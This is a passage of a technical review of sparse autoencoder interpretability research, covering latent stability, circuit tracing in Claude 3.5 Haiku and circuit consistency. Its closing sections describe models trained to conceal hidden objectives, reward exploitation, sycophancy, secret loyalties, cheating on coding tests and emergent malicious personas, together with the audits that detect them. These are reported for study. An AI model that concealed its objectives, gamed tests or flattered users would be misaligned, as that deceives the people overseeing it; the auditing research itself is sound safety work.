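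*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by training 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. It classed a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable, and the average chance of reappearing was around 75%. Paulo and Belrose used different models, layers and matching rules, so these results don't contradict their lower figures for Llama and Pythia.

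Unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions and 11% of those for stable latents. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four unstable latents were removed for every stable one because they fire less often.

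Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but unstable latents occupied a similar region of activation space across runs. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents by their directions was about as accurate on another run. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also fitted the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as those of the original run.

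The second comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the unstable latents spread over about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of a typical direction. Delisle and Tan compared subspaces from different runs with chance, for the latents most closely aligned with each model's direction of greatest variance. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, they scored 0.68 in GPT-2, compared with 0.59 by chance, and 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.04 by chance. At least for these latents, only part of the structure recurs across runs.

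Better evidence for the mechanism comes from artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues made 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in unrestricted directions and 20 crowded into one plane. Nearly all the unrestricted features reappeared in every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding alone was enough to produce unstable latents, though the team does not claim that it produces all of them in real models.

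More training didn't remove the problem. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens. The design of the SAE made more difference:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
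| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most consistent across training runs, but they have the highest reconstruction error. JumpReLU can match TopK's explained variance with far fewer unstable latents, although it needs slightly more active latents.

Repeated training also distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, which interpretability scores fail to do. Gerasimov's team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. A language model could still describe many of the latents accurately, but the share of latents that recurred across training runs collapsed. This suggests that stable latents in the trained model depend on something the model has learned.

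### One direction that dominates

Stable latents mattered more on average in those GPT-2 dictionaries, but Delisle and Tan found the opposite among the latents that seem most important. This happens because the dominant direction that can make FVU misleadingly low also distorts the usual ranking of latents.

Statisticians call the direction of greatest variance the first principal component, or PC1. If w₁ is its share of the variance and "content" means everything outside it, then

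FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

The first term is close to zero, which gives the approximation used earlier for Gemma. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is about 0.9989, so missing a third of the content adds only 0.0011 × 0.33, or roughly 0.0004, to the total. A dictionary that reproduced only PC1 would explain 99.89% of the variance, and the trained one explained 99.96%.

This problem affects published dictionaries to very different degrees. In Gemma Scope 2, content FVU is typically about twice total FVU. In Qwen Scope, a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, it is about 99 times as high, but excluding the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths makes the two nearly equal. In the original Gemma Scope, the two typically differ by 5% or less, so the split of Gemma 2's error into linear and nonlinear parts should be largely unaffected.

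The ranking problem affects people who choose which latents to study. A common method is to set each latent to zero in turn and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents by this measure had no counterpart in another training run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 latents chosen at random.

Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) show how this can happen. Let PC1 be the first axis and the activation be (12, 0). If both latents take the value 10, they contribute (6, 8) and (6, −8), which add up to (12, 0) because their parts along the second axis cancel. Setting the first latent to zero leaves (6, −8), with a squared error of 100, and 64 of that lies along the second axis, where the original activation was zero. The latent looks very important, but most of the error comes from breaking the cancellation.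 Another training run can rebuild the same activation from a pair that cancels along a different axis, and neither latent will match one from the first run.

In four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside PC1. The reconstruction of PC1 stayed intact, but the removal still caused 88 to 100% of the damage, so the example's arithmetic seems to apply to real dictionaries too.

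TopK does not favor simpler solutions, because it limits how many latents fire but not how large their values are. An ordinary sparsity penalty increases with those values, so it would favor a single latent along PC1, whose values sum to 12, over the two latents above, whose values sum to 20. Adding such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the proportion of top-50 latents shared between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

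Their main correction removes PC1 before training and adds it back afterwards, without changing the training objective. In the affected models, the shared proportion of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Splicing the corrected reconstruction into the model also did up to 44% less damage. The correction has a small advantage because it uses one extra number per token, but most of the improvement in content error remained when the researchers removed one active latent to compensate.

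For existing dictionaries, it's enough to exclude latents with a noticeable PC1 component from the ranking. This removed at most 4% of live latents and made the top 50 nearly as reproducible as retraining did.

The practical gains were more modest. The researchers tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top-ranked latents. Filtering the ranking raised the success rate from zero to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. On four text classification tasks, the average performance of probes on the corrected dictionaries was within one percentage point of that of probes on the originals.

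The correction also did little to stabilize the dictionary as a whole. Depending on the model, only 44 to 68% of all latents were shared between corrected runs, about the same range as before. In GPT-2, the share fell slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%. The dominant direction accounts for the instability of the latents people are most likely to pick, but for little of the instability in the rest.

### Latents that respond to less than their labels suggest

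A latent can appear in every run and still be misleading. Feature absorption, the fault that made a mammal latent miss pigs, is one way this can happen, since every run could learn the same pair of latents with the same gap. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains much of the difference between runs, partly because absorption gets worse with longer training, while agreement between runs improves.

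Researchers can also label a latent with a concept when it only detects a simple cue that usually accompanies that concept. Several studies had identified "reasoning features" by looking for latents that fire more strongly on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But such solutions are full of words like "wait" and "but". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the 100 latents with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into text that involved no reasoning. This was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

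For the remaining latents, a language model searched for counterexamples. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still made each latent fire, and reworded real reasoning so that the latent stopped firing. None of the latents met the team's full definition of a reasoning feature.

Sparsity itself may favour cues. In a simplified version of the team's argument, an activation has a value of 3 on one cue direction and 0.3 on each of 100 other directions, which vary with how the reasoning is worded. The cue contributes 9 to the squared length, and the other directions together contribute another 9. With perpendicular directions and λ = 1, the ordinary sparsity penalty subtracts 0.5 from every value and sets anything smaller to zero. This leaves the cue at 2.5 and removes the other 100 directions.

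The definition is strict, and few labels for abstract concepts would meet it if someone searched hard for exceptions. Inserting "wait" into a text might also make the model start to reconsider something, so a latent that reacts to the word could still be involved in reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that cues and reasoning are often coupled. But the experiment does undermine the practice of naming a latent after a difference between two sets of texts.

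### Which faults have a remedy

Some of these faults are in the measurements. They weaken the published evidence for SAEs but don't show that the dictionaries failed. They include reporting total FVU when one direction dominates, reporting editing scores without a do-nothing baseline, basing labels on a single contrast between texts, and using the two SAEBench measures that Chanin advises against. The remedy in each case is to report the missing comparison.

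Absorption and the unstable latents around PC1 are real faults of the dictionaries, but both have remedies that work reasonably well. Matryoshka training reduces absorption but makes reconstruction somewhat worse. Removing PC1 before training has almost no downside and also improves reconstruction, so there is little reason to skip it in models with a dominant direction.

The general disagreement between runs is harder to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, but this method requires training several SAEs to produce one. Using a stronger sparsity penalty takes less compute. On Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that it could raise the proportion of all latents shared between two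 runs from 62.5% to 79.4%, while the unexplained fraction of content variance rose only from 0.228 to 0.234. Raising the shared proportion above 90% required a much larger penalty, which left more than half of the content variance unexplained.

But training runs can agree and still be wrong. The ordinary sparsity penalty favours one merged latent over two separate ones, as it did for the activation (3, 4), and every run could learn the same merged latent. Adding the penalty would then make a dictionary more reproducible without bringing it closer to the features the model uses. No one has shown that a remedy for this works on a real model, where there is no list of true features to check against. The recovery of rare features is similarly unproven. Even TopK missed more than half of the features in the more realistic artificial test, although it had exactly as many latents as there were features.

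## Claude 3.5 Haiku: how much of a computation can be traced

Even a perfect dictionary of a model's activations would describe only what the model represents at each layer, not how it computes one layer from the previous one. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing those computations and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small production model at the time. The team got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those were partial.

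### Transcoders

Suppose one SAE has a "Dallas" latent just before a feed-forward layer, and another has a "Texas" latent just after it. To find out whether the first activates the second, a researcher has to trace its effect through thousands of nonlinear neurons. For example, a neuron might output only the part of its input that exceeds 1. If two latents each contribute 0.6, the input is 1.2 and the output is 0.2. Removing either latent brings the output to 0, so each one looks responsible for the whole effect.

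A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the neurons. It takes the feed-forward layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output from a few active latents. Each latent applies its threshold only after summing its inputs, so a researcher can calculate how much each earlier latent added to the sum.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

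a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l a_1 + W_dec,2→l a_2 + … + W_dec,l→l a_l

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l holds the values of that layer's latents, and ŷ_l is the predicted feed-forward output. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Letting each latent write to many layers shortens the explanations, because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced these with latents in the first layer. The average path from prompt to answer in the capital analogy fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

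The drawback is that a cross-layer transcoder needs more decoder weights than separate transcoders with the same number of latents, by a factor of roughly half the number of layers. The team estimated that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip. They still found cross-layer transcoders at least as good as separate ones for the same training compute, because the cross-layer version needed far fewer latents.

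### The replacement model

The team trained cross-layer transcoders on Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. The largest had 30 million latents across all layers for Haiku and 10 million for the research model. The team uses the term "replacement model" for a model in which the transcoder's output replaces that of every feed-forward layer at once. Replacing every layer is a much harsher test than OpenAI's splice test at a single layer of GPT-4, because errors can compound from layer to layer.

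The best replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team kept only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude trivial tokens, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. But the replacement still used the original's attention layers, so the 50% is for a partial replacement.

Haiku was harder to imitate than the research model, even though its dictionary had three times as many latents. Its transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7% with 235 latents active per token, compared with about 11.5% and 88 for the research model. A full replacement for Haiku would therefore probably match the original model less often.

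A model that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected, "local" version for each prompt they studied. At every layer and token, they added an error node equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's prediction. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier one, and the scaling factors the model uses to normalise its activations.

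The local version reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes add whatever the transcoder misses. The match would be just as exact if the transcoder had learned nothing, so the useful measure is how much of the computation is left to the error nodes.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph then represents the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. The strength of the edge from one latent to another is the first latent's value multiplied by a weight. This weight measures how strongly the first latent's output feeds the second latent's input through the residual stream and the frozen attention.

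A latent's incoming edges add up to its total input when attention and normalisation are frozen. Suppose a "Texas" latent receives 3 from a "Dallas" latent, 1 from a "state" latent and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 5, and a fifth of that is unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the team takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's inputs to sum to 1, so those of the Texas latent become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

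B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

People do the rest by hand. They read the texts on which each latent fires, label the latent, and group latents that seem to play the same role on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

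### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

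The graph contained both routes. The Dallas latents promoted a group of Texas latents, and latents for the word "capital" promoted a group that makes the model name a capital city. Both groups promoted latents for the word "Austin". The graph also had direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin, which is what a memorised association would look like.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on Haiku itself by setting groups of latents to negative multiples of their usual values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas latents but left the latents for naming a capital largely unchanged. Haiku then named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

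Next, they replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the corresponding California latents. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the original prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that Haiku has a Texas step and that its later computation uses whatever that step provides. It is weaker evidence of how much the answer normally depends on that route, because the interventions were unnaturally strong. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting latents to zero often doesn't change an answer, and that latents they switch on often need values well above their normal range. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

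Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on latents before that layer must match the graph. The informative results are the indirect effects after that layer and the change in Haiku's answer, and they give the most weight to the change in the answer.

### How much the graphs cover

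Ameisen and colleagues score a graph in two ways. *Completeness* is the share of the inputs to nodes that comes from latents and tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without ending at an error node.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness because it multiplies the explained fractions along a path. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from explained sources, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but the replacement score for a three-step chain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

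The team published these scores for one sample prompt on the 18-layer model, which ends "available via" and continues with "telephone":

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the better transcoder, 39% of the influence on this answer started at error nodes, although the average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. The two rows hardly differ in completeness, and most of the gap in the replacement score probably comes from path length. With the average path lengths from the capitals analogy, 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is 0.60 and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is 0.40, close to the measured scores. So a cross-layer transcoder can score much better while leaving nearly as much unexplained at each step.

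These scores are for the whole graph, before pruning. A graph for an acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, but only 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting. A graph small enough to read therefore explains noticeably less than the unpruned graph.

Over a larger set of prompts, both scores rose as the transcoders grew, with diminishing returns. The team also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The larger the transcoder, the less general its latents seemed to be. Extra width therefore raised the share of influence that passes through latents, but it also spread one simple function over more of them.

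The estimate of about a quarter of prompts is a different kind of measure because it depends on which prompts Lindsey and colleagues chose to try and what they found satisfying. Another team could get a very different number. Lindsey and colleagues say the estimate is hard to quantify precisely. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that even those describe only a small fraction of what Haiku does.

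Failure to find a mechanism is also hard to interpret. In about half the rhyming poems they examined, the team found latents for the planned rhyme word active before Haiku began the line. Haiku may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked latents for those words. For the same reason, the team warns that failing to find a dangerous mechanism this way would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

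Labels are another source of error. In two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check what each latent does on all 10,000 problems. They found that they had mislabelled several when working from text samples alone. For example, they had labelled one latent as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects a 6 and a 9 as final digits. Most subjects can't be checked this way, and the team expects worse mistakes there.

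### Whether the replacement works the same way

A graph can account for most of the influence and still describe the wrong mechanism. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on other latents with what the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which connections matter.

A broader test was less encouraging. The team disturbed the research model and its local replacement in the same way and compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer, particularly in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries produced better reconstructions, but they matched the direction of the changes slightly worse and their size clearly worse.

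Cross-layer transcoders may be unfaithful because they can skip steps to lower their sparsity penalty. Suppose a model detects something in layer 1 and copies the result in layer 2. A faithful dictionary needs two active latents, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single latent in layer 1 that writes to both layers. This reconstructs both outputs equally well with a lower sparsity penalty, but omits the copying step. Changing the result between the layers would then affect layer 2's output in the original model but not in the transcoder.

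*Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project posted on LessWrong, demonstrated the problem in a toy model whose computation was known. The transcoder rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. It also found preliminary signs that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour in real language models.

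Ameisen and colleagues had hoped that training the transcoder to match every layer's output, not just the final one, would keep it faithful to the model. That wouldn't help in the copying example, where every layer's output is already right. They acknowledge the risk, and note that merging in the Copenhagen graph hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. Separate transcoders for each layer are not clearly more faithful, since they matched the direction of the original model's responses about equally well. Merging makes the graphs short enough to read, but it may also remove steps that the model takes.

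### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention leaves a larger gap. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, that Haiku looked back to that word because it came after "Aunt". Older methods designed for attention could already show this.

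Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected its answer to the letter B in the question. The graph didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer by directing attention. The team later found three latents that seem to mark correct options, but much of their account of how attention uses these latents is conjecture.

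In principle, attention can be traced too. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of latents, one active on each token. With 235 latents active on each, there could be about 55,000 pairs for two tokens. Several attention heads may also perform a function jointly, in which case studying them one by one could mislead. Ameisen and colleagues consider tracing attention one of the most important problems for future work.

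The graphs miss two other kinds of computation. Inactive latents don't appear, although their inactivity can be what matters. Haiku seems to have latents for being unable to answer that are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher has to guess which inactive latents to add to the graph. Unusual text is also hard to trace. On a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and the team couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

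### Circuits that recur across examples

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. To explain an ability such as addition, researchers need a circuit (a set of parts responsible for a behaviour) that recurs across many prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether such circuits exist in five open models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic problems and science questions.

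For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every part of the model affected the correct answer and took the top 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They called circuits consistent if the task's circuit made up a large share of each example's circuit. They called a task's circuit specific if removing it harmed performance on that task more than removing other tasks' circuits did.

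Circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks were consistent but not specific. Their median overlap with the task's circuit was 88.6%, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific but not consistent, with an overlap of 3.9% and a difference of 29.4 points.

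Li and Subramani tested whether sparse dictionaries combine the strengths of both, using Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at each layer.

| Parts of the circuit | Average overlap with the task's circuit | Extra harm to own task, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 91–100% (range over tasks) | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
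| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement came from addition, where the overlap was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 13% for latents and 10% for neurons. On the three most consistent tasks, the team also tried SAEs with four times as many latents, which were no more consistent.

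A circuit shared across examples can omit the latents that determine the answer. In one task, the model has to complete sentences like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left its accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top latents cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence pattern, and that the latents that determine the name differ from example to example.

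The dictionaries may partly cause the low consistency. If an SAE splits one function over many narrow latents, as the transcoder did with "during", different examples will use different latents even when the model does the same thing. Anthropic groups latents by hand to address this, but Li and Subramani compared only ungrouped latents. Although they doubt that latents are better than neurons for finding circuits, their latent circuits performed about as well as neuron circuits with a tenth as many parts, an average of 226 compared with 2,242.

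The scoring method also had a large effect on which components were included in a circuit. Li and Subramani used two standard methods and found the same contrast between large components and neurons with both. But for the same task, only 23% of the components selected by at least one method were selected by both. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. A published circuit may therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

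The test also has the same gap as the attribution graphs. Li and Subramani kept the SAEs' errors fixed while they removed latents, so the model could still use any information in those errors. On their prompts, the unexplained share of variance ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22, so the experiment left about half of the variance untested in some late layers. They didn't test cross-layer transcoders, which might give more consistent circuits because they merge repeated steps.

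## Searches for hidden objectives and unknown causes: where sparse autoencoders helped

In most of the tests where simpler methods beat SAEs, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or produce. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains the losses. Someone who can name a concept can collect labelled examples and train a probe, or ask the model to write about it. Neither helps someone who wants to know what makes people click on a headline, or why a model has started to misbehave. An SAE gives that person a long list of candidate concepts to search. SAEs could therefore be good at discovering unknown concepts even if simpler methods are better at acting on known ones.

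Peng and colleagues count even a familiar concept as unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand. For instance, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If a latent misses half the headlines about protests, a classifier built on it misses them too. But a researcher who only needs the latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks can then label every headline by other means and test it. Such checks can rule out wrong hypotheses, but they can't supply a concept for which the dictionary has no latent.

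Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two successes. One is Anthropic's tracing of rhymes and sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they report no comparison with other methods. In the other, Movva and others trained an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. They picked the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as a headline's popularity, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models, counts of word sequences or the embeddings alone, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. The baselines are reasonable, although Movva also co-wrote Peng's position paper. But these discoveries are about headlines, and an SAE could make them while explaining little of what a language model computes.

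### A persona latent in GPT-4o

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a more direct test, because the unknown was inside the model. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, in this case of insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice on eight subjects. One model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The team wanted to know what connected the bad car advice to the suggestion of robbery.

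They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with 64 latents active per token. They then applied it, unchanged, to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed the list in three steps:

- They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000.
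- They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that made its answers most malicious.
- They tried those 40 at 15 strengths, allowed at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the best ten.

The latent with the strongest effect was number 10 in the first ranking. On web text, it fired most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fired on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character with no rules. Its peak value distinguished such prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96. The team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Most of the other nine related to sarcasm or fiction.

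This suggested a cause. During its original training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including some nasty ones who would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice would make the model imitate those characters more, including their other habits.

Steering supported this explanation. Adding the latent's direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Artificially activating the latent in the original model lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. The fine-tuning objective therefore directly rewards a more active persona latent, at least on incorrect advice.

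Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning again strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one company's model or one dictionary. The researchers then searched a million web documents for likely sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

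### How much of this was discovery

Wang and colleagues already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that brought it out, which they say made the audit fairly easy. To see how they would have done without those prompts, they ranked the latents again using only 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets.

| Latent | Rank with the test prompts | Rank with the training data only |
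|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

Someone reading down the second list would have reached the toxic persona latent after 57 others, which would have taken an afternoon. They would still have had to recognise it as the important one, because the steering tests also relied on the prompts.

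The latent could also give early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. That score didn't rise until the share of bad data reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. This model scored zero on the main evaluation too, but it was more deceptive in separate tests.

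However, monitoring only this latent would have missed other problems. The toxic persona latent was barely active in some models fine-tuned on human-written text, even though they gave answers that the grader judged misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this was probably a different effect, because many of those models' answers were also incoherent.

A successful discovery shows that a dictionary is useful, but not how much of the model it misses. Suppose any one of ten features would have led the team to the same explanation, and the dictionary has only a 20% chance of containing a latent for each, independently of the others. The chance that it contains at least one is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A dictionary that lacks most of a model's features can therefore help researchers find the cause of a broad change in behaviour quite reliably, but it would be much less reliable if the cause were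 a single rare feature.

Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and others found a direction with similar effects using a simpler method, which subtracts a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it improved several misaligned models. The method needs examples of both kinds of answer, but OpenAI's main procedure also depended on prompts that elicited the misaligned behaviour. The SAE mainly added a set of passages to read, which suggested that the direction had something to do with playing a character. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. I see no reason to doubt them, but they didn't compare the methods directly.

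*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is one of several later works that treat these results as separate ways of finding the same object. It extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists, which makes it easier to argue that they are a cause of the misalignment and not just a description of it. It also requires a matched random control, a sensible precaution because a hard enough push along any of many directions can disrupt a model.

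### The auditing game and AuditBench

A stricter test is to have people investigate a model without telling them what is wrong with it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model this way, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Wang and colleagues add that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

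This auditing game is better evidence for discovery than the persona latent, since nobody gave the teams a description of the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the teams needed an SAE, because the same study introduced a much simpler technique. Having the model write the user's next message can expose things the model has learned to hide as an assistant. Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and a team that knows the answer can't play again with a different tool.

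AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The versions cover every combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

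With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target, raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

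Some of the SAE's poor results may be due to the agent using it. On a model that cheated by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE revealed a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A person or a stronger agent might have followed up by asking about programming.

The SAE tool was also limited because it listed the most active latents on 50 general prompts without comparing them with the model from before the hidden behaviour was added. That comparison had worked very well at OpenAI. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another study in which an agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the training data much better than prompting did. Comparing a model before and after training may therefore matter more than having an SAE's dictionary of latents.

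The prompting tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, where they have an advantage because such models can be induced to reproduce those documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. AuditBench is therefore a fair reason to try prompting first, but it doesn't show that prompting would expose a well-hidden objective.

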